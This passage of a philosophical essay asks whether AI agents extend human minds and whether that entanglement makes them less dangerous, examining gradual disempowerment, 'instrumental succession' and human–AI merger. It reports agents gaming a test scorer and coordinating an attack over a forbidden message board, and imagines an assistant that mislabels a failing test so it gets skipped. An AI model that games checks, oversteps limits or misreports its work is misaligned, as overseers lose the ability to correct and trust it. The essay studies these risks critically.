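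One of Tomczyk's examples comes closer to AI agents. Researchers have built wheelchairs that respond to signals from the user's brain. Suppose a user intends to move, but an error causes the device to move the chair by itself, exactly as she wanted. Tomczyk concludes that she didn't perform this action, because the device, not her intention, was the immediate cause. The same reasoning applies to the website. Even if the agent makes every change its owner would have made, she hasn't repaired the site herself.

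Tomczyk deliberately excludes artefacts with intentions of their own, and suggests that a person combined with a conscious machine would be more like a group. Current AI agents fit neither description well, because they pursue objectives but nobody has established that they are conscious. By Tomczyk's standard, if the agent is not conscious, there may be no autonomous agent at work on the website at three in the morning. That could be the right answer for a court deciding whom to blame, but an engineer trying to protect her files would still need to know what objective the program was pursuing.

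Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI extenders can broaden a person's capabilities as a moral agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility.

### One extended agent or a team

In *Extended human agency* (2024), Jörg Noller, a philosopher at LMU Munich, defends the idea that Tomczyk rejects. He argues that none of Ihde's four relations fits AI. He rules out the alterity relation because he thinks the line between human and machine is blurring, and the background relation because he thinks it underestimates AI's importance. The embodiment relation comes closest, but he regards AI as a process that people take part in rather than an artefact like a pair of glasses. He therefore adds an "extension relationship".

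Noller argues that AI carries human purposes forward, because AI systems learn from text that people wrote for their own reasons, and other people then use the systems for further reasons. He is right about where the purposes came from, but the training text contains conflicting purposes, such as those of burglars and locksmiths, so their origin doesn't determine whose purpose a system is serving at a given time.

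He also distinguishes "heteronomous" intelligence, which carries out a purpose something else gave it, from "autonomous" intelligence, which gives itself a purpose. The July agents' interest in the scorer fits neither category well, since they probably didn't invent that interest and no person gave it to them as a purpose.

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) considers critics who find the "4E" tradition too optimistic. This tradition holds that thinking is embodied, embedded in surroundings, enacted through activity and extended into tools. Aagaard criticizes its "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their technologies cooperate. Haraldsen argues that people who make a digital system part of their thinking often adopt the aims of the company behind it.

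Noller accepts that AI can be disruptive as well as helpful, but he concludes that society should govern language models as elements of extended human agency and not as autonomous moral subjects. A system could be neither, because it can work against someone without being a moral subject.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes that people and AI systems can together form a new agent, somewhat as people form a committee. This requires that their goals align, their abilities complement each other, and their interaction be stable. The people in such a group remain agents and keep control over its goals.

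This proposal handles conflict better than Noller's because it requires alignment, which people and machines can fail to achieve. Noller describes a person whose agency has grown, which doesn't obviously account for a machine that works against that person. On the collective account, a machine with a different aim is not part of the group. OpenAI's staff and the July agents did not form a collective agent, since the staff wanted to measure hacking skills and the agents' goal was to pass the test.

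The paper's example shows how much depends on control. During a flood, a team of drones and human operators has to choose between evacuating people and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI departs from its preset plan and puts evacuation first, and the paper treats this as a sign of real agency because the whole team is committed to rescuing people. But if the operators knew that the fire was about to reach a fuel depot, they would see the same decision as drones ignoring orders and would want to overrule it at once. If they couldn't, the team would no longer be the kind the paper describes.

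The paper also addresses "cognitive bloat", the worry that a loose test would make Wikipedia's servers part of the mind of every scholar who looks something up. It proposes that a component belongs to a system only if it is inseparable from the system and the system can't process information without it. This strict test would exclude many AI agents, since a user can often switch to a competing one in an afternoon.

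### The same model in two roles

Extended-mind theorists can accept much of the discontinuity objection without giving up their view. The same language model may extend a person's mind in one use and act as a separate agent in another. The continuity thesis would then be true of some uses of AI, and asking whether it is true of a system would be a mistake.

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) similarly allows that agentic AI in medicine may sometimes still serve as a supportive tool, like conventional software that helps doctors reach decisions. This allowance also fits how engineers build agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a bare model may lack an ability that appears once engineers add software around it or put it among other agents.

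A coding assistant is a good test because a programmer can use it in both ways on the same day. In the morning she types half a line, the assistant suggests the rest, and she accepts it or keeps typing. This is a clear case of midtention. In the evening she tells the assistant to get the remaining tests to pass and goes home. It works through the night on the same files, using the same model. By the standards of Hernández-Orallo and Vold, she is now delegating a task rather than extending her mind.

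The change doesn't have to happen at an exact moment. Suppose she approves the assistant's changes on the train home, forty at a time, without reading them. She is awake and in contact with the assistant, and she endorses its work as automatically as Otto endorses his notebook, but Otto wrote the notebook himself. A more useful question is whether her judgement affects what the assistant does next. At ten it affects every line, on the train it would do so only if she read the changes, and at midnight it has no effect. Clark and Chalmers expected such intermediate cases and didn't think they threatened the clear ones.

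The next morning is a harder case for the claim about uses. Overnight the assistant has written itself notes about the code, and at ten it uses them to complete her lines. One note wrongly describes a failing test as unreliable, so the assistant keeps suggesting code that skips the test. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and they declined to give a general answer. The programmer faces that question every day, because what she treats as an extension of her own thinking now includes a decision the assistant made while working alone.

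An AI assistant can change roles while someone is using it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale of autonomy from zero to five and places the agents it studied at level two. They could send emails, run commands and manage files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. A level-three agent would recognise these situations and hand back control. So a programmer may ask a level-two agent for help with one function and find that it has also reorganised a folder.

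Otto decides how to use his notebook, and the notebook can't take on another role. The programmer also decides how to use her assistant, but whether it keeps to the role she chose depends partly on the assistant. The claim that continuity holds for uses rather than systems therefore needs an amendment, because some systems can switch from one use to another without asking the user. After months of working with the assistant by day, the programmer knows very well how it will finish her lines of code, but she may have no idea what it will do when it encounters a locked folder at night.

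## Whether being entangled with AI makes its agents less dangerous

Months of daily work with an assistant can make a programmer feel safe with it, even if she has never checked what it does overnight. Step 6 of the continuity argument extends that feeling to humanity as a whole, on the grounds that AI is part of us and so the fear of losing control of it rests on a false picture. Few writers state this so directly, but two works from May 2026 come close, and each contains a good point.

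### AI as part of the self

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) observes that people who worry about controlling AI usually treat human goals as separate from the machine. The paper says this separation fails once AI helps to form those goals. Suppose a man talks to an assistant every evening about his job, and it keeps mentioning how happy people are after moving to the country. By spring he wants to move, and the assistant finds him a house. Comparing the assistant's actions with his wishes would reveal nothing wrong, because any fault lies in how he came to have those wishes.

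Other researchers call this kind of influence "System 0", the filtering and framing that AI does before a person starts to deliberate. Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has yet tested the idea directly. They conclude that safety must come from "co-regulation", in which people and AI constrain each other. People still set goals and judge values, while AI finds patterns and explores possibilities.

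They don't claim that such a pairing is safe by default. People may lose skills, accept automated advice too readily or treat a chatbot as an oracle. People can also rely on a program the right amount but in the wrong cases. Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans, and a program would read 30 of them better than she would. She gives it 30 scans, but only 10 of those are the right ones. The worse reader then gets 40 scans, the 20 she gave the program by mistake and the 20 she should have given it but kept.

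The argument is weaker for agents. Gutoreva and colleagues think ordinary supervision fails for agents because they work through long tasks in many steps, and they give this as a reason to replace supervision with co-regulation. But if an agent works too long and too fast for its owner to supervise, she is hardly better able to co-regulate it. Gutoreva and colleagues also acknowledge that claims based mainly on chatbots may not hold for agents that work over long periods.

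One of their proposed measurements shows why close coupling is no guarantee of safety. They suggest measuring it by the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the owner of a website tosses a coin each night to decide which of two folders to lock. One agent always works in the folder she left open, and another always breaks into the one she locked. For both agents, the calculation is the same:

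mutual information = uncertainty about the agent's choice − uncertainty that remains once we know hers = 1 bit − 0 bits = 1 bit

The obedient agent and the burglar get the same score, because each one's behaviour depends completely on hers.

### A rival or an extension

The other work, Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026), is an essay by Ken Archer, who leads work on responsible AI there, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University. It draws on Husserl to argue that language already contains a structured human understanding of the world. Words like "round" and "larger than" come from people's experience of things. A language model learns how such words relate, so it extends human intelligence and could not exist without it.

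Archer and Wiltsche say the central risk to society is mistaking AI for a "rival intelligence". This mistake matters in practice because people who take a program for an autonomous mind may trust it too much. They also accept that AI systems can take harmful actions in poorly governed settings. They propose looking beyond the model to the "harness", the surrounding software that limits, checks and monitors it, and holding its builders responsible.

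This is sensible advice, and it doesn't depend on the claim that AI is no rival. An engineer who thought of an agent as an opponent would also want a harness, and would probably build a stronger one. In Archer and Wiltsche's *AI is Not Artificial*, a summary of their project, Archer goes further and says that AI is "not beyond our understanding or control" because it presupposes human intelligence. This claim is almost the same as step 6.

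Being entangled with AI doesn't necessarily make its agents less dangerous, because people can lose control of something that came entirely from human minds. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He had written every line, and the program had almost no intelligence, but it spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines before anyone could stop it.

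Wiltsche and Archer write in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world* that structures of thought "take on a life of their own" outside the head. They mean this as praise, but it makes the human origin of those structures less reassuring.

Microsoft sells AI agents, and its customers would presumably rather buy an extension of their own intelligence than a rival to it. This commercial interest doesn't refute the essay. A company might have preferred to leave out the essay's claim that builders can't share their responsibility with a model. But the reassuring parts need better evidence than a Microsoft blog post.

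### What the fear of rogue AI assumes

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) attack that fear more systematically in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for articles on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and irrelevant articles, and studied the remaining 81 for assumptions that the writers seldom defended.

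The cyborg argument also conflicts with some of these assumptions. The last column of the table covers whether an agent could be dangerous even if the assumption were false.

| Assumption in the literature | Does the cyborg argument attack it? | Does the danger from agents depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines are rivals, and machines are overtaking us | Yes | No: an agent can break into a server without being cleverer than people |
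| AI is a stand-alone agent, with no companies or infrastructure behind it | Yes | No: the agents in the July 2026 attack ran on a company's computers |
| AI will become conscious or develop human-like motives | Partly, by denying that it is a separate being | No: a program can pursue an objective without either |
| Researchers can calculate when a catastrophe will happen, or how likely it is | No | No: people take precautions against many dangers they can't put a number on |
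| Humans will lose control suddenly | Partly, by stressing gradual change | No: they could lose it over decades |

Bareis and colleagues are right that many writers have argued badly, and their complaint that these writers leave out companies and infrastructure is especially useful. But they also call the predicted futures speculative "wishful worries", which their review can't establish, because bad arguments for a danger aren't evidence of safety. The articles they reviewed also predate the incidents of 2026, so the review doesn't assess what agents have done since.

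Including the companies in the account doesn't always make AI seem less alarming, either. Leggett's article, one of the few they praise for including them, compares out-of-control AI to a corporate market machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

### Posthumanism as a comfort

Some critics think the idea that humans and machines are entangled has made scholars too relaxed about AI. Schlienger, in the 2024 conference paper *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, makes this charge against a literal reading of posthumanism, a movement that questions the borders between humans and everything else. He mainly criticizes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. He reads her as seeing no absolute line between bodily existence and computer simulation, and as treating the human tradition as a stage on the way to something posthuman. He finds in such work "a sense of appeasement"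 towards strong AI, meaning machines with minds of their own.

If "human" was never a fixed category, a world run by machines might look like our next form rather than our defeat. The charge is partly unfair to Hayles, who described the dream of leaving the body behind in order to criticise it. But even a reader who accepts that the category is fluid still has to consider particular people, who would like to keep some say over their lives.

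Schlienger himself holds a version of the continuity thesis. He says the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand, and that we "do AI" while AI can't act on us. He argues that all software is human writing, so any thinking in a machine belongs to the people who wrote and deployed it. Like Hipólito, he warns that people can avoid responsibility by calling a machine autonomous.

Schlienger's argument has dated quickly because it relies on the claim that people wrote every line of code. Estep (2026) reports in *Instrumental succession* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Schlienger could reply that Claude learned from human programmers. But then "human writing" would include anything derived from what people wrote, and we can infer little from that about who is directing it now.

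His comparison with writing also counts against his argument. He follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida in stressing that a text still functions when its author is gone and it is read in a new context. If code is like that, its authors can't control everything it does.

### Parts that harm the whole

Even if AI is part of us, it could still harm us. Cancer cells are part of the body, and they kill it by continuing to divide when other cells stop. Biologists explain this by pointing out that selection works on cells as well as on whole organisms, and what benefits one may not benefit the other (Rainey, 2023, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*).

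Rainey describes an experiment that distinguishes being together from working together. Two colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent marker. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to yellow, the color of an even mixture, both types survived.

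The red and green cells shared a well and its food in both versions. Only the experimenters' choice of wells protected the slower cells. If the analogy holds, living closely with AI won't protect people unless something rewards people and AI for succeeding together.

Smartphones are a more familiar example. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks argue that users and their phones are at least sometimes like hosts and parasites. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes their remark that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it. So a single closely coupled system can contain two sets of aims, which is enough for conflict whether or not one party is biological and the other is a machine.

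### The cost of switching off

Brown says in ANU's *Smartphones* that a host has to detect exploitation and be able to respond to it. She thinks phone users struggle to detect it because it is often hidden, and struggle to respond because they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation, which makes it hard to put the phone down.

A simple rule shows how much this matters for agents. If switching an agent off would prevent the damage, it makes sense to do so when

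probability of damage × size of damage > cost of switching off

Suppose the website's owner would lose £100,000 if her agent deleted her customer records. In the first year, an engineer could take over the agent's work for £2,000, so she should switch it off if she thinks the chance of disaster is above 2%. Three years later, the agent has rewritten most of the site, and nobody else understands it. Replacing the agent would now cost £50,000, so she should keep it running unless she thinks the chance is above 50%. Her dependence has made it reasonable to tolerate a much larger risk, and she has probably become worse at judging that risk too.

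Whole economies could end up in her position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "irreversible entanglement" for a future in which people can't remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. It compares AI with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm. People would also have lost the skills they needed to take back control.

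Dependence could lead to that outcome, but it doesn't have to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. It uses two numbers to distinguish people's current influence from their long-term prospects. H, which runs from 0 to 1, represents how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the estimated probability that they will keep meaningful agency or recover it.

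A patient under anaesthetic has an H close to zero, but her Q is high because she will almost certainly wake up. A firm can have a high H and a low Q if its managers still make every decision but the last employee who could run the business without AI is about to retire. The slogan that humans have always depended on technology is mostly about H, while the danger depends much more on Q.

### Handing over control without a fight

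Estep describes how people might lose control even if no agent ever opposed them. He starts from the classic argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an AI with a fixed final goal would have reason to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal. Russell, another AI researcher, summarized the point about self-protection as "you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead".

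Estep thinks this argument was designed for a different kind of machine, because a language model has no final goal of its own. It serves millions of users at once and contains their constantly changing goals "as a river contains water". Many people would conclude from this alone that nobody needs to worry about a takeover.

Estep also sees the same behaviour in the people who run the models. AI companies protect their models from attack and interruption, and guard the models' weights, the numbers that store what training produced, against theft and copying. They also improve the models and buy more and more chips and electricity for them. The companies do this for ordinary commercial reasons, so a model can be preserved without having an instinct for self-preservation.

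The companies also give the models a growing share of this work, including improving models. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's new code before February 2025, when the company launched its coding tool. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Estep expects them to become less involved as the models' output becomes too difficult to check. He calls the process "instrumental succession" and compares it to a car with two sets of controls, in which the computer learns from the driver and gradually takes over until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

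The website's owner could go through the same process. At first she approves each repair. Then she lets the agent make repairs alone, because it has never made a bad one. She lets it choose the hosting company and manage the backups. Later she lets it hire other agents and decide when to update itself. Each decision saves her time, and the agent never resists her. By the time she wonders whether to replace it, the agent is the only adviser who knows enough to answer.

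A supporter of the continuity thesis can describe all of this. People have always relied on technologies and lost abilities as a result, as Stiegler argued, and in this case the lost abilities include overseeing the technology. This can happen even if AI is not an outsider and has no goals of its own, so step 6 fails even if the discontinuity objection is wrong. Someone who thinks of AI as part of humanity should find it natural to ask which parts of humanity still make the decisions.

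Estep compares his thesis with *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI systems never coordinate to seek power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and AI would reduce that need.

Writers on gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, and this weakens their forecasts. Estep's main evidence is about code at one company, which had unusually good reasons to delegate coding to AI. Courts and hospitals might move more slowly, and a bad accident might lead them to take some tasks back from AI.

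Estep's claim that models have no lasting goals is also open to doubt, since the July agents pursued passing scores even when this went against what they knew of their user's wishes. But his thesis would hold if he were wrong about this, because companies that hand over control to a system with no goals could also hand it over to one with goals, perhaps without noticing the difference. Estep doesn't rule out a hostile takeover, but he thinks an AI late in the succession might not need one.

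### Merger as a safeguard

Estep's remedy is for humans to merge with AI. He thinks the merger has already begun, because language models are built from human thought and reflect human values. Future hybrids might represent one person or a whole group, and they needn't look human. He also suggests joining the world's major AI systems into one coordinated system, which would end the race between them. In his view, this would protect people from both extinction and irrelevance.

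The proposal assumes that a human who merges with AI keeps some influence over the result, but the history of life gives reason to doubt this. Rainey's examples of merger include the ancestor of our own cells, which formed when one simple cell engulfed another. The engulfed cell's descendants are mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Merger has saved them from extinction for more than a billion years, but they can't live alone, and nobody would say that they have much influence over what we do.

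Rainey thinks people and AI could merge in a similar way through a simple law requiring everyone to carry an AI device. Parents would pass its contents on to their children's devices. Selection would favour pairs of people and devices that did well together, and people would come to depend on their devices as the devices already depend on them. He finds it alarming how easily this could be done, and he worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what the devices pass on. In his bacteria, somebody had to keep choosing the yellow wells. Estep doesn't say who or what would do the choosing for humans and AI.

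A merger might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to become one cognitive individual, even if natural selection came to act on it as a unit. Without that organisation, the human and the AI would remain separate parties, only more closely connected. A brain implant that pursued something its owner didn't want would be harder to escape than an agent on a server.

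Estep also recommends having AI design the merger, which is another case of instrumental succession. If the AI's objectives were slightly wrong, it would be setting the terms on which people gave up the ability to correct it. Joining the major AI systems together would make this worse, because no rival system would be left to expose a fault. Estep replies that a single AI with nothing to fear would have no further reason to expand destructively, and he treats this as the default assumption. He may be right, but people couldn't confirm it until after the merger.

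He wants humans to stay in the loop while AI improves itself, and he wants governance to cover companies as well as models. But he also advises against "unnecessary guardrails" and against technically blocking communication that would let separate AI systems merge. Following the advice on guardrails requires knowing beforehand which ones are necessary. The July attack is a reason to keep at least some barriers between agents, since the agents organised it over a message board they were not supposed to have.

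### Separate parties that are still entangled

Even if an agent is a separate party that may work against us, safety takes more than containment and off switches, and philosophers who write about entanglement still have something to add. Someone who rejects step 6 can make the opposite mistake of overlooking this.

But somebody has to decide to use the off switch. If she relies on the agent's reports to judge how well it is doing, or has forgotten how to manage without it, she may leave a working switch unused. Gutoreva and colleagues direct attention to the supervisor's judgement, which is useful even if AI is no part of anyone's self. Entanglement also determines what an agent can reach. An agent with its owner's passwords, diary and bank details has more ways to work against her than one without them.

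People entangled with AI can also change the world in ways that containing an agent would not prevent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. For example, reporters at one local newspaper might write their own stories, while reporters at a competitor approve stories from an assistant that makes council meetings sound angrier than they were. None of the reporters wants this, but the assistant's stories are cheap to produce and popular, and the first newspaper closes. The town's news is now angrier, although no agent has broken a rule or tried to evade human control.

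*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes more broadly that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough. Even if every firm had an obedient system, the firms together could still produce an economy in which most people have no influence.

The two kinds of danger call for partly different precautions. Locks and outside records help against an agent that may be pursuing other goals, but they do little for an owner who has forgotten how her own website works. She would do better to run the site without the agent for one weekend a month. That would keep the agent easy to switch off and might also reveal changes it had never reported. But her competitors can save money by skipping the exercise, and in most months nothing will go wrong for them.
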